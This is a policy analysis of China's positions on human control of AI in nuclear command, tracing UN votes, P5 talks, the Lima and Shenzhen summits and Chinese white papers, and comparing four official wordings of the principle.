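Pakistan objected to the draft for two reasons, according to RSIS. It wanted the text to cover risks from AI and nuclear weapons beyond command systems, and it said the draft overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their NC3 and how much they disclose about it.

Israel and North Korea do not appear to have explained their votes on the draft. But when North Korea rejected paragraphs in other texts, it told the committee that no resolution should question or discuss its right to nuclear weapons.

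### Why three authors of the 2022 pledge voted no

In a joint explanation with the United Kingdom and the United States, France said the three could not support the resolution because it did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, control and communications, according to RSIS.

This description of the text is largely fair. One introductory paragraph does mention opportunities, but only for disarmament, where AI might help with verification, transparency and accountability. The resolution does not mention that AI might also make nuclear command safer. ORF lists the benefits that governments hope for, including better early warning, fewer false alarms and perhaps the prevention of an accidental launch. A government that expects AI to reduce false alarms has reason to dislike a text that presents AI in nuclear command only as a danger.

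The complaint about missing benefits does not by itself explain why the three Western powers voted no. Paragraph 1 does not ban AI from NC3, and neither did the 2022 wording. Other governments made much the same complaint but did not vote against the text. Australia said it would have benefited from more balance, and Switzerland wanted it to explain how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, yet both voted in favour. Japan, a US ally, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and India abstained partly for the same reason.

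Another reason, according to RSIS, is that these states wanted to prevent the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create about how nuclear-armed states should behave. ORF similarly believes that they were avoiding future commitments that might constrain their strategy. Both explanations are analysts' interpretations of the votes, but they fit the difference between the two texts. In 2022 the three governments described their own policy in their own words, whereas in 2025 governments without nuclear weapons made a demand of them, asked them to publish how they would meet it, and arranged to discuss the matter again a year later.

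The United States had a further reason to vote against resolution 80/23 that France and the United Kingdom apparently did not share. It had turned against UN texts on military AI in general, voting for one in 2024 but against the 2025 version, resolution 80/58. The Arms Control Association links this stance to Donald Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose 80/58, so their votes against 80/23 must have had more to do with nuclear weapons than with UN discussion of AI.

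### China's explanation

China explained its vote on Mexico's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's list. It probably did so on 31 October, because the list places it between the joint Western explanation, delivered that day, and those of 3 November. According to a brief summary by RSIS, China abstained, but its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states.

That summary leaves China's reasons unclear, because the other four states had given different ones. Russia thought the Assembly was acting too early and that the nuclear-armed states should lead. The three Western states complained that the text left out the benefits of AI. China may have agreed with one of these arguments or with parts of both. Mexico could have answered the Western objection by adding a paragraph, but better drafting could hardly have met Russia's objection to discussing the subject in the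 Assembly at that stage.

China also spoke the day before the vote, directly after Russia had called on delegations to reject the draft. The Chinese delegate talked only about Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament and did not take up Russia's appeal, but part of the statement bears on Mexico's text. China objected to a uniform standard of nuclear transparency for all states. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate argued that states differ in the size of their nuclear forces, their policies and their security environment, so each should take transparency measures voluntarily and in line with national conditions.

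The same objection could apply to paragraph 2 of resolution 80/23, which urges all nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on human control. Pakistan raised a similar point about differing practices against Mexico's draft. Mexico had partly addressed this by making reports to other forums voluntary and subject to national security, but the call to publish a policy has no such qualification. China's remarks on Japan's draft show its general attitude to nuclear transparency, but they do not establish that it raised the issue against Mexico's draft.

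China and the United States were also arguing over transparency. On 3 November the US delegate accused China of building up its nuclear forces "rapidly and opaquely" and said that China and Russia had not engaged in meaningful arms control. Given this dispute, a promise by China to publish its doctrine on nuclear command would have invited questions about the rest of its arsenal.

### The broader resolution on military AI

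China treated resolution 80/58 differently. The Assembly adopted it by a large majority. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists all five states that voted against it (Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and all five that abstained (Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia). China is on neither list, so it must have voted in favour unless it missed the vote, which is unlikely because it voted on other First Committee texts at the same meeting.

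The resolution was less demanding of governments than 80/23. It contained no demand about nuclear command and no request to publish doctrine. It covered both the opportunities and the challenges of military AI, a balance that many delegations found lacking in Mexico's draft. Its main practical result was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, with a summary for the next Assembly.

At the same meeting, the Assembly also adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with China among the seven states that abstained. The resolution called on states to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations. China accepted a general discussion of military AI in the Assembly but did not support the two texts that called for more specific commitments from governments. Three votes are too few to establish a rule, and the texts also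 differed in other ways.

At the same meeting, China voted against Japan's disarmament resolution, along with Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia. Its delegate had called that text unbalanced and heavily politicised and complained that Japan had ignored Chinese amendments. China could also have joined the rest of the P5 in voting against Mexico's resolution, but it chose to abstain.

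## Talks among the nuclear-weapon states

China co-wrote two nuclear texts with the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France in the winter of 2021–22, and its chief arms control official proposed then that the five also discuss AI. The five have kept meeting under Russian, Chinese and British chairs, but the chairs' published accounts do not mention AI. In November 2026, officials from China, Russia and the United States reportedly discussed a pledge on AI in nuclear command before their presidents met in Shenzhen, but the presidents' declaration does not contain one.

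### What China signed in 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 the five governments submitted a joint working paper, *Strategic risk reduction*, to the coming NPT review conference. It is mostly about how nuclear powers can avoid misreading each other. The five list the tools they already use, such as hotlines, advance notice of missile launches, talks on nuclear doctrine, and political statements of restraint, which a government may make alone, with one other state or in a group. China therefore had no objection in principle to joint political statements about nuclear restraint.

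Some of the 2021 paper's content also reappeared in the three-power statement less than eight months later. In both, the governments say they do not target their weapons at any other state's territory, and both deal with giving leaders enough time to decide in a crisis. The sentence on human control is new in the three-power statement, since the 2021 paper mentions neither AI nor the role of people in a decision to use nuclear weapons.

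China had joined P5 statements before. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints statements from 2011, 2012 and 2013 in which all five states supported immediately starting negotiations on a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. China also led the group's work on a shared glossary of nuclear terms.

In January 2022 the P5 stated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The statement grew out of a meeting of their senior officials the month before. Countryman (2025), a former US assistant secretary of state who chairs the board of the Arms Control Association, recalls in *The Potential of the P5 Process* that each of the five insisted on adding its own text, which diluted the original sentence. A new statement on AI would probably be slow to negotiate, since the five governments each insisted on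 additions even to a sentence that Washington and Moscow had agreed on in the 1980s.

On 4 January 2022, just after the statement appeared, Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, told reporters in Beijing that the P5 process should cover more than nuclear issues. He suggested outer space, missile defence, and "even AI and other emerging technologies", according to The Japan Times (2022). China thus offered to discuss AI with the other four states before the three Western powers had written their sentence on human control.

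Fu offered to discuss strategic stability in general and did not propose a commitment on nuclear command. He listed AI next to missile defence, where the United States has the most to lose from limits. In 2025 Russia used a similar argument at the UN against treating AI in NC3 as a separate subject. Fu had asked only for a wider agenda and had not made talks on AI conditional on the other items.

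### The Russian chair

Seven weeks after Fu spoke, Russia invaded Ukraine, and senior officials of the five states almost stopped meeting. Countryman writes that from then until early 2025, officials two ranks lower met less often and kept to two topics, nuclear posture and risk reduction. These meetings were Russian nuclear officials' only meaningful contact with their Western counterparts. Some participants told him that their discussions were often more substantive than those among their superiors.

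Russia chaired the P5 process in 2023 and 2024. Its published releases cover meetings in Riyadh on 29 February 2024 and in Geneva on 23 July 2024. They list the place, date and participants but no agenda, so their not mentioning AI is only weak evidence of what the delegates discussed. By contrast, the P5 statement of 2013, also written under a Russian chair, ran to several pages and covered the subjects one by one.

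Better evidence comes from June 2024, when an unofficial group of experts from the five countries met online to discuss AI in NC3. *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), a summary by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) and its partner, reports that the experts saw the P5 process as the obvious place for such talks and considered whom governments should send "if talks got started". This suggests the talks had not started by then, a month before Russia's last meeting as chair.

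The experts also noted that the five had not managed to agree even on a general declaration that humans remain responsible for decisions on nuclear use. It is not clear from this whether the governments had tried to negotiate one. The experts attributed the governments' caution to secrecy, competition, a belief that the technology was still immature and, in some cases, denial that there was any risk.

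### The Chinese chair

China took over as chair after the Geneva meeting and convened officials from the five states in Dubai on 4 December 2024, less than three weeks after Xi and Biden had affirmed human control in Lima. The Dubai meeting would have been a good opportunity to ask the other three to join that affirmation. China's press release reports that the five had a candid discussion of nuclear doctrines and considered it useful for avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, but it mentions neither AI nor the Lima statement.

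Someone may have raised human control in Dubai, since nuclear doctrine can include the question of who may order the use of nuclear weapons. As chair, China could not impose an agenda on the P5, but it wrote its own press release. It did not use the release to say that it had raised the subject or to publicise the principle it had just affirmed.

In March 2025 Countryman published a list of topics for the P5 that included extending the China–US principle to all five states and putting it into practice. He also noted that China had circulated a paper urging all five to adopt no-first-use but had not discussed it in substance with the others. He had shared many of his ideas for the process with Chinese officials when China's term began.

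### The British chair and the dispute over closed talks

The United Kingdom became chair in September 2025 and held two meetings by the end of the year. The part of its national report reprinted in the briefing book mentions exchanges on doctrines, how each side perceives strategic risk and practical steps to reduce that risk, but it does not mention AI either.

*P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, a European Leadership Network commentary published in April 2026, refers to "the absence of structured P5 engagement" on how AI is changing relations among nuclear-armed states. It recommends that governments include technologists in their delegations, perhaps set up a working group, and develop minimum standards that cover meaningful human control.

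According to the European Leadership Network, a think tank, both sides held the process back. Russia and, to a lesser extent, China resisted agreeing on more risk-reduction measures, though in recent months they had been willing to discuss specific tools. The Western governments refused to do "business as usual" with Russia, and the British government was wary of widening the agenda or inviting more senior officials. Fu's 2022 proposal would have required a wider agenda, so the lack of talks on AI cannot be attributed to China alone.

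Other accounts of the same period seem to conflict. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) says AI and nuclear weapons were "also being discussed in the inter-governmental fora". In its July 2026 fact sheet, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting human control into practice.

The Strategic Foresight Group and the Arms Control Association can both be right. The Strategic Foresight Group's statement, from December 2024, gives only one example, the bilateral meeting between Biden and Xi. The Arms Control Association was writing about a narrower subject a year and a half later. Officials may well have mentioned AI in closed P5 sessions on doctrine or risk, but there is no good evidence that AI became a regular agenda item or that the five worked on common rules.

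### What unofficial experts could agree on

The Strategic Foresight Group and GCSP have brought together experts from the five countries since the early 2020s, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In December 2023 they devoted one session to AI in NC3, and in 2024 they made it the main subject. The organisers also consulted the five governments' disarmament ambassadors separately, which gave those governments a chance to hear what the experts were considering.

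The experts held their largest meeting on the subject in Geneva in December 2024, the same week as the Dubai session. GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) reports that they generally welcomed the Lima statement and the human-control language in the Seoul Blueprint, which China had declined to endorse three months earlier. They said humans should always make decisions on the use of nuclear weapons and governments must not automate launches.

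Some of their recommendations were stricter than anything a government had signed. The summary advises against using neural networks, the technology behind today's language models and image recognition, in any military system, especially a nuclear one, because they behave unpredictably. It accepts simpler programs that follow fixed rules to aid decisions, if people can compare the results with another source. By contrast, the United States, the United Kingdom and France complained at the UN a year later that Mexico's resolution ignored the benefits of AI for nuclear command.

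The Strategic Foresight Group's version of the human-control principle is also broad. It includes human assessment of the information AI systems give decision-makers, which brings it closer to the 2022 wording than to the Lima statement. The GCSP summary calls transparency about the use of AI critical and says the five should discuss how they are fitting AI into their doctrines. The Strategic Foresight Group, however, considers transparency ideal but hard to achieve, because it would require verification that does not look practical in the short term.

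Neither organiser attributes views to experts from particular countries, so it is unclear whether the Chinese experts who took part supported the ban on neural networks, welcomed the Blueprint, or had doubts about transparency. They were not speaking for their government. GCSP mentions "several conflicting views" and says its summary is not a consensus document.

Two of the proposals would have suited China's earlier role in the process. One was to add terms on AI and NC3 to the P5 glossary, whose drafting China had led. This would also have partly addressed Russia and India's later complaint at the UN that governments lack shared definitions. The other was to assign the subject to a new expert track attached to the official P5 process.

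A smaller meeting in Beijing gives a clearer idea of what Chinese participants could accept. On 11–14 October 2025, current and former Chinese officials and experts met American and other Asian specialists to discuss "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government checks its own safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*, the participants agreed that nuclear-armed states should each carry out such a review and that future work could cover weaknesses that AI, cyber attacks and space systems might create. They also wanted to promote the reviews through the P5, perhaps in a short joint statement modelled on the one of January 2022.

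The participants stressed that a review requires no treaty or verification, and that governments need not share the results. Mexico's draft, which the First Committee voted on later that month, asked nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies on human control. China abstained, whereas Chinese participants in Beijing had been comfortable with a review kept inside each government. But the organisers still listed promoting a review in China as a future task, so the Chinese government had evidently not committed to one.

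### The 2026 review conference

The P5 traditionally issue a joint statement before an NPT review conference, but none has affirmed human control of nuclear weapons. When the 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April, its final document was the best chance for common wording on AI.

According to InDepthNews, only Russia had opposed the language on AI that negotiators removed from the draft. Russia affirmed the role of human judgement in its own name at the same conference, so it apparently objected to a shared commitment on the subject.

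China does not appear as an opponent in that account. It may have been content with the passage, or it may have disliked it and left the objecting to Russia, since one state's objection is enough under a consensus rule. It may also have cared more about other parts of the text. The five nuclear-weapon states together forced out passages on disarmament negotiations, so China was prepared to press its objections at this conference when they mattered enough. The episode is weak evidence that China could have accepted a sentence on AI in an NPT document.

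No government had to state its position, because any sentence on AI would have failed with the rest of the document. Relations among the largest nuclear powers were already poor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, which had limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February with no successor. US worries about China's nuclear build-up were among the obstacles to extending it.

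### Preparing for Shenzhen

In early November 2026 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported, citing unnamed sources, that China, Russia and the United States were discussing a commitment to control the use of AI in nuclear arsenals. The three governments had reportedly spent several weeks working out an agenda for a meeting of their presidents alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. VietTimes' *Ông Trump, ông Tập và ông Putin có thể cùng bàn cách*, a long summary in Vietnamese, says that working groups had discussed AI in critical weapon systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war.

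AI had become prominent partly because China, Russia and the United States could not agree on much else. The sources said that negotiators had largely dropped the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons as topics. Washington kept asking for three-way nuclear arms control, which China has long rejected because its arsenal is much smaller. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) also reports that the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia was ready to talk about nuclear disarmament but China opposed having it on the agenda.

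One of the sources called AI in nuclear command a relatively safe choice, old and unoriginal but easy to achieve and in line with existing policies. China would have had to repeat to three presidents roughly what Xi had already told President Biden in Lima. Another source said that Beijing had proposed discussing nuclear transparency as a milder alternative to full talks on strategic stability. This proposal is surprising because China has objected at the UN to a uniform standard of transparency, though a conversation among three governments would not commit it to publishing anything.

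According to the same report's sources, the US and Chinese governments came close to an agreement on human control in 2023, but it collapsed at the last minute. In Lima a year later, according to the report, they issued separate statements rather than a joint document.

Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that some agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and their command systems was a possible result. She thought advance notice of missile launches would be the easiest practical step. China had drawn criticism in July for testing a submarine-launched missile without giving other countries the usual notice.

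One source said the preparations were progressing slowly, and a week before the summit the three presidents' crowded schedules were still a problem. Vedomosti (2026), a Russian business newspaper, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing wanted each leader to read a prepared statement, while the Trump administration wanted a freer exchange. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the three were in contact, according to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*.

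### The declaration and who left AI out

The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points, on reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, limits on the International Criminal Court, and nuclear weapons. In the last, the presidents repeat the P5's 2022 sentence on nuclear war and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI, human control or nuclear command.

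Ozimek (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries published similar versions of the declaration, which differ mainly in the order in which they name the leaders and countries. The omission is therefore not a matter of translation.

Russia is the most likely of the three to have resisted a sentence on AI. The South China Morning Post, without citing a source, described Moscow as more cautious than Beijing about formal limits on AI in nuclear command because they might restrict its military freedom of action. The newspaper also said Russia had not publicly supported the US–Chinese position on human control, which is doubtful given Russia's statement to the NPT parties earlier in the year. But the reported caution is consistent with Russia's vote against resolution 80/23 and its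 opposition to the language on AI at the review conference.

This is still circumstantial, because there is no public evidence that any draft of the declaration mentioned AI, or that Russia removed such a sentence. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, offered a simpler explanation for the thin result, telling ABC Color's *Del petróleo a la IA* (2026) that the governments fell back on a formula from 1985 because they had not done the technical preparation. That fits the reports of slow progress and late haggling over format, although a one-sentence pledge on human control would not have needed much technical work.

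Wang Wen of Renmin University in Beijing told the same newspaper that the three had to focus on areas where a minimal consensus was possible. Under that approach, one government's reservation is enough to remove a subject, even if the other two have no objection. As host, China had some influence over the text, but these reports give no indication that it opposed a sentence on AI.

There are some signs that the United States and China got further without Russia, as one would expect if Russia was the obstacle. Trump said after the summit that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times. The next day his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision by "SI", the administration's term for advanced AI, and did not want it to act on its own in major military operations.

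Bessent's remarks, quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small Pakistani technology site, are one side's account of a private conversation. As quoted, they do not mention nuclear weapons. An understanding on "major military actions" would presumably include a nuclear strike, so it would be broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in Lima both governments put the principle in writing.

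For now, the promised dialogue on nuclear risks is the most obvious place for the three to return to the subject. The declaration sets no date for the dialogue, though China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would stay in contact at working level. Daniel Fried of the Atlantic Council, another US think tank, called China's participation a "modest advance" towards bringing China into nuclear talks. France and the United Kingdom, which have belonged to the P5 process since it began, are not part of the new dialogue.

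## What China says in its own name

China has affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons at least twice, in Lima in November 2024 and in its April 2026 national report to the NPT review conference. In its 2021 position paper and 2025 white paper, it asked for human control of "relevant" weapons systems without saying whether these include nuclear weapons. In a 2023 initiative on AI governance, it urged major countries to be prudent with military AI. None of these texts extends the principle of human control to the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding.

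### Weapons in general, 2021 and 2023

On 13 December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called the paper the country's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI, according to Xinhua (2021). Three weeks later Fu Cong suggested that the P5 discuss AI.

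The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) contains the sentence that later Chinese documents build on: "Relevant weapon systems must be under human control". China adds that efforts must be made to ensure that people can suspend such systems at any time. It also wants humans to bear final responsibility and governments to avoid using immature technologies that could have serious consequences. The paper doesn't define "relevant". It also doesn't mention nuclear weapons, which is unsurprising given the conference it was written for. The closest it comes is a paragraph on strategic security, in which China asks major countries not to seek absolute military advantage and to prevent miscalculation.

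The demand about suspension suits drones better than nuclear missiles, because operators can recall a drone after launch but not a ballistic missile. Applied to nuclear forces, the demand could cover only the steps before launch. By itself, it would also allow a system that chose its own targets as long as a person could stop it, which is the "on the loop" arrangement.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In the text China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI. That sentence does not mention weapons systems, nuclear or otherwise. It reuses language from the 2021 paper, and a version of it appeared again in Lima.

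### How the Lima statement came about

Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024 during the Asia-Pacific summit in Peru, two months before Biden left office. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has three sentences on AI. The leaders affirm the need to address AI risks, cooperate on safety and "promote AI for good for all". They also affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Finally, they stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

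Much of this was already Chinese policy. "AI for good" and "prudent and responsible manner" both appear in the 2021 position paper. The sentence on nuclear weapons was new for China. The passage looks like a compromise in which China kept its familiar phrases and the United States got the sentence on nuclear weapons, but without the phrase "informing and executing". This is an inference from the wording, not a participant's account.

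The White House attributed the agreement to a "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" and to the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the UN. Nover wrote in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that it was the first time the two powers had agreed on the point.

The Lima agreement was probably harder to reach than the White House suggested. The US appeal of May 2024 implies that China had not yet made a public commitment that satisfied Washington. Two years later, unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that a similar agreement had collapsed at the last minute in 2023. Both accounts are consistent with Chinese reluctance, but neither proves it. The United States may have addressed its appeal to China and Russia together to apply pressure, whatever the state of private talks, and either side could have caused the 2023 collapse.

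The two governments issued separate summaries of the Lima meeting instead of signing a single document, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* published them together. According to Dawn, the official Chinese summary "echoed" the point about nuclear weapons, although the Foreign Ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment. China's publication of the point matters because a government can more easily disown a claim that only the other side has made, such as Bessent's account of what Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen. China repeated the sentence almost word for word in 2026, which removed any remaining doubt about its commitment.

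Biden and Xi affirmed a "need" for human control but promised nothing about their own forces. The three Western powers had gone further in 2022, writing that "we will maintain" human control. The word "maintain" in the Lima sentence implies that humans already control the decision to use nuclear weapons in both countries, but neither president explained how, or what would count as losing that control.

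In an October 2025 commentary, RSIS called the Lima statement an important signal to other countries, with or without nuclear weapons. But the United States and China were both exploring other uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and RSIS thought they were unlikely to agree to limit those uses, even if both stood by what their presidents had affirmed.

### The 2025 white paper omits Lima

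China published a white paper on arms control on 27 November 2025, a year after Lima and four days before the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) describes it as Beijing's first comprehensive statement on the subject since outside analysts identified a large expansion of Chinese nuclear forces in 2021. The white paper does not repeat the Lima sentence.

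*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office, covers nuclear weapons and military AI in separate parts. In the nuclear part, China describes a highly centralised command in which units carry out the orders of the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. China also says it is improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response. AI could be useful in all three, but China does not mention it in that part.

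In the white paper's part on military AI, China writes that final responsibility must rest with humans, who must control "all relevant weapons systems" so that nothing happens without authorisation. China added "all" and the stated purpose to its 2021 wording, and dropped the demand that humans be able to suspend the systems at any time. The surrounding text is about recent regional wars, drone swarms, "intelligent weapon platforms" and AI-assisted systems. The white paper links AI to nuclear matters only in its opening survey of world security, where China lists AI with missile defence, outer space and cyberspace as forces changing the strategic balance between offence and defence.

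The Arms Control Association's fact sheet on human control of nuclear weapons includes the sentence on weapons systems as one of two Chinese statements. The sentence can be read as covering nuclear weapons, since a nuclear missile is a weapons system and "all" is a broad word. But "relevant" most naturally means relevant to AI, so the sentence would cover a nuclear missile only if AI played some part in operating it. The sentence is much weaker evidence of China's nuclear policy than the Lima statement.

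### The April 2026 national report

On 21 April 2026, six days before the NPT review conference opened, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the country's national report, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The report, written for all parties to the treaty, restates the AI passage from Lima almost in full, including the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet, last reviewed three months later, does not mention the report. Its list of Chinese statements ends with the white paper, although it cites the 2026 reports of three other nuclear powers.

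China included the sentence even though its relations with Washington were poor. Elsewhere in the report, it condemns the US Golden Dome missile defence programme and US strikes on Iran. China chose to keep citing the statement more than a year after Biden left office.

But China presents the principle as something two presidents affirmed in November 2024, not as a rule of its own nuclear command. The affirmation appears in a paragraph about working with other countries on strategic stability, where it follows two joint statements with Russia. Much earlier in the report, China describes how it commands its nuclear forces. It says that the forces normally stay at a moderate level of alert, which rises on the order of the Central Military Commission when the country faces a nuclear threat, and that laws and technical safeguards prevent accidental or unauthorised launches. This description clearly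 implies that people give the orders, but it does not mention AI.

The Shenzhen declaration seven months later, as printed by Xinhua, does not repeat the principle.

### What the United States, France and Russia reported

The five nuclear-weapon states agreed in 2013 to use common headings in their national reports, which makes them easier to compare. According to the Arms Control Association, three of the states other than China also addressed human control in 2026, each referring specifically to nuclear weapons.

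The United States made the most explicit commitment, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France put its reference to the 2022 commitment in a section headed "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use". Russia wrote that it continuously ensures that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its top military and political leaders.

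Russia's sentence is hard to compare with the others, partly because the available English version is an unofficial machine translation. "The field of nuclear weapons" could include early warning as well as launch, but a "decisive role" for humans still allows machines to do a lot, and Russia does not specify which steps it means.

The French and Chinese reports both refer back to a text agreed with other governments. France cited a promise about its own forces in the section on control of its weapons, while China cited a shared view about what is needed in a section on diplomacy. China could have removed most of this difference by adding a sentence to its paragraph on nuclear command stating that humans will always take the decision. That sentence would not have committed China to the broad wording or required it to disclose anything about its warning systems.

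### Four wordings and one false alarm

The texts differ in what they place under human control, and in how firmly.

| Wording | What humans must control | Refers to nuclear weapons | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow wording, Lima 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | A need affirmed by two presidents |
| Broad wording, three powers 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes | A promise by three governments about their own forces |
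| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | NC3 systems, including those that integrate AI | Yes | A demand by the General Assembly |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Not in this sentence | A principle China calls essential |

Suppose satellites and radars send their data to an AI program, which discards most signals as noise and classifies the rest. It sends the head of state a warning of approaching missiles before any officer checks the raw data. The head of state, acting alone, orders a launch, and crews carry it out. But the program has misclassified space debris as missiles, an error that RSIS considers possible.

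This arrangement satisfies the narrow wording of the Lima sentence, which Biden and Xi both affirmed. A human made the decision, and the sentence sets no condition on the quality of the information or who checked it.

The broad wording is harder to satisfy. The launch itself meets it, since a person ordered the launch and other people executed it. But the warning informed the decision, and it was surely critical, because without it the leader would have had no reason to launch. The wording requires humans to control that step and be involved in it, and they did neither. A government could still argue that the software merely sorted data and that the critical act was the leader's own assessment of the alert, because the 2022 text does not list the critical actions. Whether "informing" covers the warning system therefore depends on how each government reads it.

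Resolution 80/23 covers the warning system more directly, because it demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems themselves, and most Western governments count early warning as part of NC3. A filter that nobody supervises would seem not to meet that demand. But the resolution does not define oversight, so an official might claim that engineers had provided it by testing the software beforehand. In Chinese usage, NC3 refers mainly to the software of technical command systems. That definition might exclude the satellites but could hardly exclude the program that analyses their data.

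The arrangement probably satisfies the white paper's sentence. The missiles are weapons systems, and they stayed under human control until the leader ordered their launch. A program that only issues warnings is not obviously a weapons system. The launch was also authorised, since the leader had the authority to order it. A software error caused a nuclear attack, but the attack does not clearly breach either of the principles China has stated.

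The example would satisfy all four wordings if officers could compare the alert with data from a separate source and reject it before it reached the leader. It would violate even the narrow wording if the system launched automatically unless the leader intervened in time. The wordings therefore differ mainly in how they treat systems that shape the decision without making it. Shanahan expects AI to be used first in these systems.

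The example's relevance to China depends partly on how Chinese forces would respond to a warning. The Pentagon claims that China is progressing towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it launch before the first incoming warheads explode. Liang notes that what the white paper says about early warning and rapid response does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. With such a capability, a Chinese leader might have to decide whether to launch based on the warning alone. If China instead waited until it had been hit, it would recognize a false alarm when no warheads exploded.

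### What Chinese writers mean by control

China's texts emphasise who has authority over the weapons. The white paper calls for human control to prevent "unauthorized actions", and the national report stresses that nuclear forces follow the orders of the Central Military Commission exactly. Neither discusses how the commission would know whether a warning was true.

*Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2025) makes this idea explicit. Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai who has taken part in unofficial talks with Americans, urges the two presidents to reaffirm that nuclear weapons stay under human control. He says the aim is to prevent "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, and so secure the "national leadership's absolute control of nuclear weapons". On this view, a general who launched without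 orders would be as much of a problem as a computer that did. The leader in the example would still be in full control.

Jiang, who does not speak for the government, thinks secure authority is not enough. He reports that Chinese strategists think AI could make NC3 faster and more resilient, but that an adversary could feed the AI false data and mislead the leaders who rely on it. He wants safeguards beyond a human in the loop, including parallel backup systems and tests of whether people can understand an algorithm's output. He also proposes that the two governments explore a ban on nuclear-armed unmanned platforms, starting with disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait.

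Some of these proposals would bring China close to the broad wording in practice, because they cover the information that reaches a leader as well as the order to launch. RSIS also finds that Chinese experts debate using AI in situational awareness and missile targeting, although official Chinese documents do not discuss AI in NC3. Jiang recommends that Beijing and Washington compare their definitions of "human control" and their measures for maintaining it, a discussion the Lima statement left for later.

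## The view that China objects to the forum, not the principle

China affirmed human control of nuclear weapons with the United States at a meeting of their presidents, but it has declined several texts that came from larger groups. One explanation is that it accepts the principle and objects to the setting. In one version of this view, China distrusts rules written by the United States and its allies, and wants rules to be made at the UN or with China as an author. In the other, China saves the promise for talks with the United States, where it might get something in return. The first version does not easily explain why China abstained on resolution 80/23, a UN text whose only Western sponsors were Austria, Ireland and Malta, all outside NATO. The second is hard to reconcile with September 2026, when Xi and Trump agreed on AI talks in Washington but published no pledge on nuclear weapons.

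### Who writes the rules

Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Fox News (2024) in the week of the Seoul summit that China is "always wary" of international agreements that it has not designed or helped to organise. He thought China had probably stayed out of the Blueprint because it generally dislikes signing multilateral agreements.

China's public response at the time is compatible with this view. Asked about the Blueprint the day after the summit, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning did not say why China had declined it. She said the Chinese delegation had explained "China's principles of AI governance" in Seoul, and pointed reporters to China's own text, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

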